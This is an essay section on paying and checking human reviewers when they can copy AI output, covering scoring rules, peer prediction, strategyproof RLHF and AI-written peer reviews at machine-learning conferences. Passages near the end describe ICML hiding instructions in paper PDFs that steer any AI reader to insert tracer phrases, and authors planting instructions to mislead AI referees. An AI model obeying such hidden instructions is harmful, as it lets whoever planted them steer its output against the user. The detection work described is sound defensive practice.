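A company can also check reviewers on real cases by asking someone else to judge the same cases. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study contracts in which the designer can pay for a second opinion after seeing a first result. In their example, a company buys computer code from an AI service without knowing how good a model the service used. The company can test almost for free whether the code compiles, then pay an expert to inspect it more closely. The contract states in advance which first results will lead to an inspection and how much the service will earn in each case.

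The photograph company could use this idea by getting a second opinion on every label the reviewer changes and paying the reviewer a bonus for each correction the second person confirms. In the small model, effort is the AI error rate times the bonus. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a bonus of $25 produces an effort of 0.5, and the company again pays 25 cents a case, plus the price of ten second opinions a day. The limits on accuracy-based pay don't apply, because this bonus depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final answer is right, so a reviewer who copies the AI earns nothing.

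However, the bonus has to rise as the AI improves, reaching $500 at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and the company needs to know the error rate to set the bonus. The company also needs a penalty for wrong corrections, or reviewers will change labels at random in the hope of a bonus. The company learns nothing about missed errors from second opinions on changed labels. To find those errors, it would have to recheck unchanged labels, which would take about 100 second opinions for each missed error and cost much more than detecting misses with planted errors.

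The cost of inspection can cancel the benefit of good work. Garbuz and colleagues give an example in which good work is worth 2 to the company and costs the worker 1, but the company needs an inspection, which also costs 1, to tell it from bad work. The company has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so it gains nothing. If the company could trust the worker, the work would create a surplus of 1.

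Inspecting at random reduces that cost, but Garbuz and colleagues prove that there may then be no best contract, because the company can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising a larger reward. The same problem arises with planted errors in the small model if each one costs money to prepare. Halving the planting rate and doubling the bonus leaves effort and expected pay unchanged but halves the preparation cost. If the photograph company kept doing this, it would eventually plant one error every 20 working days and offer $10,000 for finding it. Few reviewers would work steadily for such a rare bonus. One solution Garbuz and colleagues consider is a rule that an inspected result can never earn more than the same result would have earned without an inspection.

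The second reviewer also has to be willing to check. If they see the AI's label and the first reviewer's correction, they may agree with one of them without checking. Hiding both would be better, although it makes each second opinion slower. The company could then plant any errors the first reviewer missed among other reviewers' cases. This would add the kinds of error that are missing when the company collects only the mistakes its reviewers have already caught.

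## Whether honest reports can be obtained when reviewers can copy the AI

Some reviewers mislead the designer by copying the AI. Others examine the case carefully but exaggerate what they believe because they care about the outcome. Planted errors give reviewers a reason to look carefully, but they require cases whose answers the designer already knows. They also don't stop reviewers from exaggerating to get the outcome they want.

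### Paying for honest probabilities

For some cases the correct answer becomes known later, as when a biopsy shows whether a tumour was there or a court decides whether a post was defamatory. In these cases the designer can ask the reviewer for a probability and pay according to the outcome.

Let r be the reported chance that the AI's label is wrong, and let θ be 1 if it turns out to be wrong and 0 if it turns out to be right. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the reviewer's pay from r and θ. The rule is proper if reviewers can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than what they believe. A common example is the quadratic rule, which pays

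1 − (θ − r)²

dollars. The table shows what a reviewer who believes there is a 70 per cent chance of an error can expect to earn from different reports.

| Reported chance of an error | Pay if the label is wrong | Pay if the label is right | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

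Under this rule, a report that differs from the reviewer's belief by d costs the reviewer d² dollars on average. Some other sensible-looking rules reward misreporting. If the company paid 1 − |θ − r| dollars instead, the same reviewer would expect 58 cents for reporting 70 per cent and 70 cents for reporting 100 per cent, and so would expect to earn more by feigning certainty.

### Why an honest reviewer may still not look

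A proper scoring rule pays reviewers to report their beliefs honestly, even if they haven't looked at the case, so the designer also needs the pay to rise when they look. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, work out which proper rule increases pay the most for looking when the pay for each case must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. They became interested in the problem because the standard rules had failed when used to grade students' reviews of each other's work.

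Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer is 50 per cent likely to be right, and examining the case will move that belief to either 40 or 60. Under the quadratic rule, examining the case raises expected pay from 75 cents to 76. A rule that pays $1 for naming the right answer, and nothing for the wrong one, raises it from 50 cents to 60. That increase is ten times as large, and Li and colleagues prove that no proper rule with a $1 maximum can do better here. But a reviewer who is 60 per cent sure earns just as much by reporting 90, so the designer learns only which answer the reviewer thinks more likely. Mixing in a little of the quadratic rule would again give the reviewer a reason to report their exact belief.

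To find the best rule, the designer has to know what reviewers would believe without looking at the case (their starting belief). Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule, which doesn't use the starting belief, can do much worse than the best rule when looking reveals little. If the best rule would raise expected pay by c dollars, the quadratic rule may raise it by only c² dollars. No other rule that doesn't use the starting belief can guarantee more than a constant multiple of c².

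When AI errors are rare, even the best payment rule must offer a large reward for catching one. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2 per cent of cases and looking at a case reveals whether the AI is right. Looking raises expected pay by only two cents for each dollar of maximum pay. If looking takes effort worth 12.5 cents, the company must pay $6.25 for flagging an error and about 13 cents for passing a good label. The reviewer expects to earn 25 cents a case. This average stays the same as the AI improves, but at an error rate of 0.1 per cent the reward for catching an error has to reach $125. Rahman's contract for the monitor Robinson also has a modest average cost but requires a huge payment on rare occasions.

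When a case has several aspects, scoring each one and adding up the results can give reviewers much less incentive to read carefully than paying them for one aspect they choose after reading. Suppose a paper has ten yes-or-no aspects, each as likely to be good as bad, and reading the paper has a one in ten chance of settling any given aspect. If the company pays 10 cents for each correct answer, reading raises expected pay by 5 cents. If it instead pays $1 for a correct answer on the one aspect the reviewer chooses, reading raises expected pay by about 33 cents, because there is a 65 per cent chance that reading settles at least one aspect.

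That calculation assumes a reviewer reads everything or nothing. A reviewer who could read one aspect at a time would stop at the first clear answer. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), Hartline and colleagues model people who choose their effort on each task separately. In that setting, a near-optimal rule requires several correct predictions instead of one.

### Known answers to questions of taste

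Companies that train language models ask people which of two answers they prefer, and there may be no right choice. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying these annotators based on their choices in a few comparisons where nearly everyone would agree.

In one version of the model, an annotator considers a comparison properly with probability *a* and otherwise picks at random. On questions with an obvious answer, the annotator is right with probability (1 + *a*)/2, so a score of 80 per cent suggests that *a* is about 0.6. The company estimates *a* from the golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

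In ordinary statistics, a test like this becomes reliable very quickly as the number of questions, n, grows. But annotators who know they would pass easily can relax until they are close to failing, which keeps the result uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this, the company's loss compared with observing effort directly is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to

1/√(n log n).

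Going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts that figure by a little more than half.

They find golden questions by using a reward model, which is software trained to predict people's preferences, and selecting the comparisons it predicts with the most confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, more than 90 per cent of its predictions matched the human choice among the top tenth of comparisons by confidence.

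They then tested 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some golden questions looked like ordinary comparisons, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the golden questions right were also more accurate on the rest of the work. This gap was larger for the questions that looked ordinary, so hidden golden questions are better at identifying careful annotators. The experiment didn't compare people with and without a bonus, so it can't show that basing bonuses on these questions makes anyone more careful.

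This method should catch people who click at random, but it is poorly suited to catching people who copy an AI. The company has selected the comparisons that are easiest for a model, so an annotator who submits a good model's choices will pass.

### Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other

Even if nobody will ever know the right answer, the designer can compare reviewers' reports with one another. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their reports predict other people's. Their version required the designer to know in advance how closely honest reports should match. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed that requirement for yes-or-no questions in 2013 by using each person's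 answers to many questions.

The method adds a point when two reviewers give the same answer on the same case, and subtracts a point when one reviewer's answer on that case matches the other's answer on a different case. A reviewer's expected score is therefore

P(agree on the same case) − P(agree on different cases).

The subtraction removes the reward for agreeing without effort. If two people call every photograph "animal", their answers match as often on different photographs as on the same one, so they score zero.

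Suppose half of the photographs contain an animal, and reviewers who work are right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree on the same photograph when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their reports on different photographs agree half the time, so each reviewer expects a score of 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

Now suppose both reviewers can see the answers of an AI that is also right 90 per cent of the time. If they both copy it, they always agree on the same photograph and agree half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5 without doing any work. If the AI's errors are independent of the colleague's, a reviewer whose colleague works honestly has no reason to work either, because someone who copies the AI will match the colleague 82 per cent of the time, as often as someone who works.

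If the company knows what the AI said, it can prevent this by subtracting the rate of agreement on different photographs that have the same AI label. Two reviewers who copy the AI always agree on those photographs, as they do on the same photograph, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. Among photographs that the AI labels "animal", a reviewer who works says "animal" 82 per cent of the time, so two such reviewers agree on different photographs with a probability of 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.705. They agree on the same photograph with a probability that is also 0.82, so their score is 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115.

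| What the two reviewers do | Ordinary score | Score using only photographs with the same AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.32 | 0.115 |
| Both copy the AI | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies, the other works | 0.32 | 0 |

A reviewer now scores higher by working than by copying the AI, provided the colleague works too. If the colleague copies, both score zero whatever the reviewer does. The method therefore relies on each reviewer expecting the other to make an effort.

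The reward also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI error rate is p and reviewers are right with probability h, the score for work is

2p(1 − p)(2h − 1)².

When the AI's error rate is 1 per cent, the reward for work falls to about 0.013 points. To cover effort worth 12.5 cents, the company would have to pay about $1.09 a point at an error rate of 10 per cent and $9.86 a point at 1 per cent. A single comparison can also score −1, which would mean fining the reviewer. If the company can't collect fines and adds a point to every score to avoid them, it will pay about $10 a case at an error rate of 1 per cent. Averaging many comparisons before paying would make the extra point mostly unnecessary, but would not increase the reward for work.

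The company might also question whether the reviews are worth paying for, because when two of these reviewers independently disagree with an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the odds are still 99 to 81 that the AI is right.

### Detecting copied answers

Zhang and colleagues developed this way of comparing reviewers for use in crowdsourcing, where people label data online and may secretly ask a chatbot for the answers. The company doesn't know which chatbot people use, so it has to generate its own AI labels and hope they resemble the copied ones.

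Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works on two sets of human labels. In one, people had judged whether 3,459 social-media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people had stated preferences between pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers had five language models label the same material three times each, then measured how much two sets of labels still had in common after accounting for a third set from an AI.

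Adjusting for the AI's labels never removed all the similarity between copied answers, even when the same model had produced all the AI labels. But with the same model, two people's answers had more in common after the adjustment than a person's and the AI's did, so honest work would score higher than copying. When the company's model differed from the one being copied, much more of the similarity often remained. A company that shows reviewers its own AI's output therefore has an easier problem, at least until reviewers start consulting a different AI.

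The method's guarantees also depend on how people cheat. If reviewers work on some questions and copy or guess on the rest, Zhang and colleagues require only that honest reports have more in common with each other than copied ones do. A reviewer could also use a more elaborate strategy, such as judging each comment honestly but reporting "toxic" if either they or the AI labeled it that way. The method can rule out every such strategy only if the company's AI labels account for almost all the similarity between copied answers, and the tests showed that they do not.

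To test how well the score identifies cheats, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen simulated cheat, averaged over many mixtures of the three kinds. An uninformative score would get 0.50.

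| Task | Plain agreement | Peer prediction | Peer prediction that allows for AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Allowing for AI labels changed the average score little on three of the tasks but a lot on the fourth. It helped more in the worst mixtures. On the preference task, ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or less in a tenth of the mixtures, so it rated cheats above honest workers there. The new method's tenth-percentile score was 0.77.

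Some real workers still scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult questions or were also cheating. A company that dismissed people on this evidence would dismiss some honest ones. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier. If a newer model imitated human judgments more closely, honest work would add less to the model's answers, and the score would distinguish honest workers from cheats less reliably.

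### Spot checks against peer prediction

A designer who can get trusted answers to some cases must still decide how to pay for reviews of the others. For example, a university can have a teaching assistant regrade a few of the essays that students have graded for each other. It can pay students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays, and either use peer prediction or pay a flat amount for the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues for the flat amount.

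Gao and colleagues argue that people can coordinate on things that are easy to see. A student grading an essay can see its length at a glance. If everyone grades by length, they will agree perfectly, and peer prediction will reward them for it. Gao and colleagues prove that when the designer doesn't know how honest reports are distributed, no payment scheme based on reports alone can guarantee that honest work is the best arrangement for everyone.

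Suppose students give grades of pass or fail, length has nothing to do with quality, and careful grading takes effort worth 8 cents. Students earn $1 per point on the same score as before, which gives careful graders 32 cents an essay, whether the university compares them with the assistant or with each other. Grading by length earns nothing when the assistant checks. Let s be the share of essays the assistant checks. With flat pay for the rest, careful grading is worthwhile when

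0.32s ≥ 0.08,

so checking 25 per cent is enough. With peer prediction for the rest, a class that grades by length earns 50 cents on every unchecked essay. Careful grading leaves everyone better off than that only if

0.32 − 0.08 ≥ 0.5(1 − s),

which means checking at least 52 per cent. Peer prediction has more than doubled the checking, because it pays students to ignore quality together. Gao and colleagues show that the same ordering holds for all the peer-prediction methods they examined, under mild conditions.

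Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the reward for matching a trusted answer, although doubling it would halve the number of checks needed. They also calculate pay by adding up rewards for each case, whereas a tournament that pays people by rank can often motivate the same effort for less money. They assume, too, that people who make no effort all see the same thing and therefore agree perfectly.

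Without that last assumption, peer prediction can do well. Xu and colleagues simulated a tournament in which 50 workers each labelled 50 items, with five workers on each item. When the aim was to sustain an effort of 0.6 out of 1, paying workers simply for agreeing with each other worked better than checking 60 per cent of the items against the truth. Paying for agreement did much worse when everyone's effort was low, because each worker's score then depended on other workers' careless answers.

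But in the simulation, workers who made no effort guessed at random, so they had nothing to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues accept that easily obtained shared information remains a potentially very strong objection. Reviewers who can see an AI's answer always have such information, so the assumption that Xu and colleagues criticise is close to the truth. Unlike the university, the company knows what the AI said, so it can subtract the agreement that comes from copying, though not the agreement that comes from judging essays by their length.

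Spot checks are vulnerable to copying too. Gao and colleagues assume that, when a check is certain, careful work matches the trusted answer often enough to be worth the effort. But a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time gains nothing over one who copies an equally accurate AI, however many cases the company checks. If reviewers instead correct the AI's output, spot checks on ordinary cases become more expensive as the AI improves, as do the other forms of accuracy-based pay that Yin and colleagues study.

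### Reviewers who care about the outcome

The moderator who wants a post removed has already looked at the case, so rewards for looking don't make the report honest. In the earlier example, the moderator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the post breaks the rules, but has to report more than 70 per cent to outweigh the AI's lower estimate and get the post removed.

A proper scoring rule penalizes this exaggeration, but only slightly. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of $1, reporting just over 70 instead of 60 lowers the moderator's expected pay by about one cent. A moderator who values the removal at more than that will exaggerate. To deter someone who values it at $1, the company would have to raise the maximum pay to $100 a case.

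The same temptation exists for people who help to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, software infers what they value, and developers train the model to give answers that fit those values. An annotator with strong political views may care more about how the finished model behaves than about the pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what such annotators can achieve by misreporting their preferences, and whether a method can stop them without paying them to be honest.

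One of their examples has two annotators and two ways for the model to answer. Suppose Ana cares only about concise answers and Ben only about friendly ones. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while style B scores 0.75 for conciseness and 0 for friendliness. If both annotators report honestly, the total value is 1 for style A and 0.75 for style B, so the developer chooses A.

Ana can do better by pretending to dislike friendliness. Whenever she sees two equally concise answers, she chooses the colder one, so the software infers that she values friendliness at −1. Style A now appears to be worth 0 to her and 0.5 to Ben, while B appears to be worth 0.75 to her and 0 to him. The developer chooses B, which raises Ana's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's from 0.5 to 0.

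Larger groups of annotators aren't necessarily safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, because it accompanies something that annotator wants a little. The resulting model is almost worthless to everyone else.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the total benefit of the best model. The proof uses a theorem from the 1970s about voting rules that don't involve chance. If there are at least three possible outcomes and nobody can manipulate the rule, one voter must decide everything. With ten annotators, if that voter's favourite outcome is worthless to the other nine, the method may achieve only a tenth of the possible benefit.

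They therefore propose a method that permits small gains from lying. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about errors in those estimates. Suppose three annotators value friendliness at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the third claims a value of 5, the average rises from 0.5 to about 1.9, but the median stays at 0.4.

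The protection requires that the developer can adjust every feature independently, for instance by making the model friendlier without making it less concise. Ana's trick worked partly because the developer had only two styles to choose from. Under this assumption, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons each annotator makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit, provided they cover the range of ways the model might behave.

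Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the chosen model approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This conclusion relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators mildly dislike jokes, valuing them at −0.1, and 40 per cent love them, valuing them at 1. The average is 0.34, so the model that benefits people most would joke. The median is −0.1, so the method would train the model not to joke, however many annotators the developer hired.

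## Scientific peer review, where reviewers can let AI write the report

Journals and scientific conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, mostly without pay. Researchers can decline, or accept and read the paper with more or less care. They can now also accept and let an AI chatbot write the report. Better AI can therefore change who agrees to review, how hard reviewers work and whether their reports reflect their own opinions.

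Editors may not notice these changes, because reviews are hard to check. To find out whether a report is sound, an editor has to read the paper, which is the job the reviewer was supposed to do. Comparing several reports doesn't settle the matter, since careful reviewers often disagree. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS compared the decisions of two independent committees. They differed on about a quarter of papers, according to Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

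The workload has also grown. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Its main track alone needed about 91,000 reviews in 2026, or roughly five from each reviewer. A chatbot can produce a plausible review in minutes, instead of the hours a careful one takes.

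### Declining, shirking or working

Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models a reviewer with three options: decline the invitation, accept and read the paper (work), or accept and send an AI-written report without evaluating the paper (shirk). In a version of Hakobyan's main example with the units turned into dollars, accepting an invitation costs $8 in deadlines and administration. A report that looks thorough earns the reviewer $25 worth of reputation. Reading the paper takes effort worth c dollars, which varies from person to person. Let γ be how convincing an AI-written report looks, from 0 to 1. The payoffs are

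work: 25 − 8 − c

shirk: 25γ − 8

decline: 0.

Shirking is better for a reviewer than declining when 25γ is more than 8, so when γ is above 0.32. Suppose a journal invites 80 people. For ten of them, reading the paper takes effort worth $7, $8 and so on up to $16. For the other 70, it takes effort worth more than $17, so working is never worthwhile.

| How convincing AI reports look (γ) | Payoff from shirking | People who accept | People who read the paper |
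|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −$3.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.33 | $0.25 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.50 | $4.50 | 80 | 6 |

When γ passes 0.32, the editor suddenly finds it much easier to recruit reviewers, but the share of reports based on reading falls from 100 to 12.5 per cent. Hakobyan's example has the same drop. Average effort falls because 70 people who used to decline now send AI reports, while the ten conscientious people still read the papers. If the editor collects two reports on a paper, there is about a three in four chance that neither reviewer has read it. As AI improves further, some of the conscientious people start shirking too, because a report based on reading looks only slightly better than one from a chatbot.

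The drop is sudden because Hakobyan assumes that everyone finds accepting equally tiresome and values reputation equally, so all 70 change their minds at once. If people differed, the number of shirkers would rise gradually. Hakobyan also assumes that reviewers either read a paper properly or don't read it at all, and acknowledges that allowing for degrees of effort would soften the drop. The size of the drop depends on how many people used to decline. If half of those invited had already been accepting and reading, the share of reports based on reading would fall only to 50 per cent.

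Some conferences, including ICML, require certain authors to review. These authors can't decline, so they choose only between working and shirking, and they read the paper if c is less than 25(1 − γ). For these reviewers, there is no threshold below which AI is harmless. Even at γ = 0.20, a reviewer whose effort c is worth more than $20 will shirk.

### Why an editor might accept more papers

Authors also use AI, mainly to improve how their papers read. Hakobyan assumes that this polishing makes a paper look better without making it better. Suppose 100 authors each spend $100 polishing a paper for a journal that accepts 30. The journal still accepts 30, so together the authors have spent $10,000 for nothing, but any author who stopped alone would have a lower chance of acceptance.

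Polishing a paper impresses only the reviewers who read it. When reviewers shirk, authors have less reason to polish, so they save money while the journal accepts as many papers as before. In the model, authors as a group therefore benefit from bad reviewing. The editor is worse off because the reports are less informative about which papers are good.

The editor can pay for software that detects AI-written reports, and discard those it finds. If it catches half of the 70 AI reports in the example, 45 reports remain. Ten of these are based on reading the paper, which raises the share of such reports from 12.5 to 22 per cent. But polish now matters more, so authors polish their papers more. Hakobyan requires that a reform leave authors no worse off, so the editor compensates them by accepting a larger share of papers. Before AI reports become worthwhile, the advice is instead to accept fewer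 papers, because in the main example authors gain more from reduced polishing than they lose from additional rejections.

This advice depends heavily on another assumption, which is that reviewers ignore the risk of detection when they decide what to do. Suppose instead that they expect to be caught with probability *d*, and that being caught costs them the $25γ and a further $5 in reputation. Hakobyan's formula for the payoff from shirking then becomes

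25γ(1 − *d*) − 5*d* − 8.

At γ = 0.50 this is negative once *d* exceeds about 26 per cent. The 70 shirkers again decline to review, and the ten people who agree to review all read the paper. The argument for accepting more papers is then much weaker, because authors in the example gain from a lower acceptance rate when every reviewer reads. However, the editor again has only ten willing reviewers.

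Reviewers may also distrust an AI's report because authors may have hidden instructions in the paper to mislead the AI. Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, models referees who sometimes read papers themselves for this reason.

### How many reviews AI writes

The best-known estimate comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran this software on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. The software sorts each review into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

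To measure false alarms, Emi also ran the software on reviews for the 2022 conference, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It classified none of them as fully AI-generated, and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI. Pangram benefits commercially from a high estimate, but an independent test of its software in 2025 found a false-positive rate below one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, fewer than 80 of the 15,899 reviews would be false alarms.

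It is less clear what the reviewers behind those reports did. We can't tell from the 2022 reviews how the software treats text that a person drafted and an AI rewrote. Kim and colleagues cite a test on about 50,000 reviews in which five detectors often labelled such text as AI-written. Some of the ICLR reviewers may therefore have read the paper closely and asked a chatbot to write up their notes, which would count as working in Hakobyan's terms.

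Reviews with more AI involvement gave papers higher scores. Emi argues that many reviewers therefore handed over their judgment, since scores should be about the same if they used AI only for wording. This is some evidence of shirking, but the scores may also be higher because lenient or less expert reviewers are more likely to use AI.

### What conferences have done about it

After complaints about its 2026 reviews, ICLR used AI-detection software to flag suspicious ones. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, then had to confirm that a flagged review was very poor, for instance because it made false claims or cited papers that don't exist. The organisers said that reviewers who posted such reviews would face penalties, including rejection of their own papers. The penalties were for poor reviews, and ICLR used signs of AI use mainly to find them.

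ICML banned all AI use by reviewers in 2025. In 2026 it offered two policies. One banned AI at every stage, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors could insist on the ban for their papers, and the conference matched papers with reviewers willing to follow the required policy.

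To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the check found 795 reviews by 506 people, and that a person verified each case. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reports. It also rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers who were also authors had broken the ban.

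The trap mainly catches reviewers who give the whole PDF to a chatbot and paste its answer into the review form. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say that it is easy to evade and that it was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Kim and colleagues later surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those who had been caught, and 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using AI. If these respondents were typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, the trap caught about 18 per cent of those who broke the ban.

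In the dollar example with γ = 0.50, an 18 per cent chance of being caught would deter shirking if the penalty were worth more than $12.50, half the value of a thorough-looking report. Most researchers would surely value a paper at a leading conference at more than that. Yet hundreds of people pasted in AI reviews. Some may not have known about the trap, and others had no paper of their own at stake. Many of those who admitted breaking the ban probably used AI for wording or background reading, so they weren't shirking in the model's sense.

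The penalty may still have had some effect. The same hidden phrases appeared in about 1.5 per cent of reviews under the ban and 2.9 per cent under the permissive policy, where ICML took no action over them. But reviewers had a say in which policy they followed, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

In 2026, NeurIPS also used hidden instructions to enforce a rule against uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, found the instructions in a paper and at first rejected it because he thought its authors had planted them. Auer also objected that a trap damages the trust that volunteer reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had strongly supported it because they were tired of reviewers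 pasting in AI text.

### Effects on reviews and on willingness to review

ICML also ran a randomised trial of its two policies. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, it moved a random tenth to the ban on AI use. Kim and colleagues found that ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of these papers and 26.5 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average scores and reviewers' confidence were also nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

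In a second comparison, ICML randomly assigned one of two policies to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either. On papers reviewed by both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. This time, area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

These results show that the choice of policy mattered little, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of AI-written reviews, because many people ignored the ban. Pangram's software classified 48 per cent of reviews by people assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent for the other group. The policy therefore changed the source of the writing in only about 13 of every 100 reviews. If those reviews account for any effect on scores, AI writing could raise or lower a score by about half a point and the result would still be within the trial's margin of error. That is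 large enough to matter for a borderline paper, and the trial therefore does not rule out the generosity that Emi observed.

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's AI-detection software on 10,389 reviews from the journal *Organization Science* and found some AI use in over 30 per cent of recent ones. They compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI text were harder to read and paid more attention to theory and less to data. Readability formulas count things like the length of words and sentences, so the first finding doesn't mean that the criticisms were worse. The shift away from data is more worrying, because a reviewer who hasn't studied the paper may find it easier to write generally about its theory.

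Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that AI reviews changed editors' decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a fully AI-written set of reviews raising the chance of rejection by about 15 percentage points or lowering it by about nine. They think editors probably disregarded those reviews and relied on their own judgment or on other reviewers. If so, poor reviews made more work for editors. The journal went from about 30 active senior editors to about 60 as submissions rose by 42 per cent.

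Hakobyan's model predicts that AI makes people more willing to review, but neither study measures this. The closest evidence comes from ICML, where about 34 per cent of reviewers said they preferred the permissive policy, 16 per cent preferred the ban, and the rest would accept either. A conference that banned AI for everyone might therefore lose some reviewers, but people who prefer the permissive policy may still agree to review under a ban.

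### The case for letting AI help

The best evidence that AI can improve reviews comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, in which an AI read each report after the reviewer had written it. Thakkar and colleagues built a system that checked reports for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks, at a cost of about 50 cents a review. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, the system privately sent suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

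Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6 per cent revised their reports, compared with 9.4 per cent of a control group that received none. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reports clearer and more informative than the originals. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the conference had selected a review for feedback.

This is good evidence that reviewers found the suggestions useful, but weaker evidence that they judged papers more accurately. The reports that reviewers chose to revise grew by an average of 80 words, and people tend to overrate long reviews. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. The reviewers who revised may also have already been the most attentive. For example, those who submitted their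 reviews early were more likely to revise them.

Human reviewers can also perform poorly. In another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could find certain flaws of this kind. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) goes further than the ICLR trial and proposes using language models as a structured first reviewer to relieve the strain on journals. If human reviewers often miss serious errors, a good AI's report could be better than the human report it replaces, even if the reviewer who submits it hasn't read the paper. In that case, the editor would do better to ask the AI directly than to give a reviewer credit for passing on its answer.

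### Changing what researchers gain

Gartenberg and colleagues, all editors at *Organization Science*, put much of the blame on universities that reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. They compared 48 business schools that had increased their output sharply after a list of prestigious journals appeared in 2005 with 48 similar schools that hadn't. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more at the first group, and most of the difference was in papers with signs of AI writing. Growth in output is a rough measure of how schools reward publishing, but schools rarely disclose their reward policies.

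The editors regard bans on AI as unrealistic and oppose automatically rejecting papers based on a detector's score. They suggest that journals consider submission fees that rise for authors with several papers under review, with allowances for those who can't afford them. They also say universities should read researchers' work when deciding promotions, instead of counting papers. Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) that research evaluation needs to be redesigned from scratch.

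### What the three views would have a conference do

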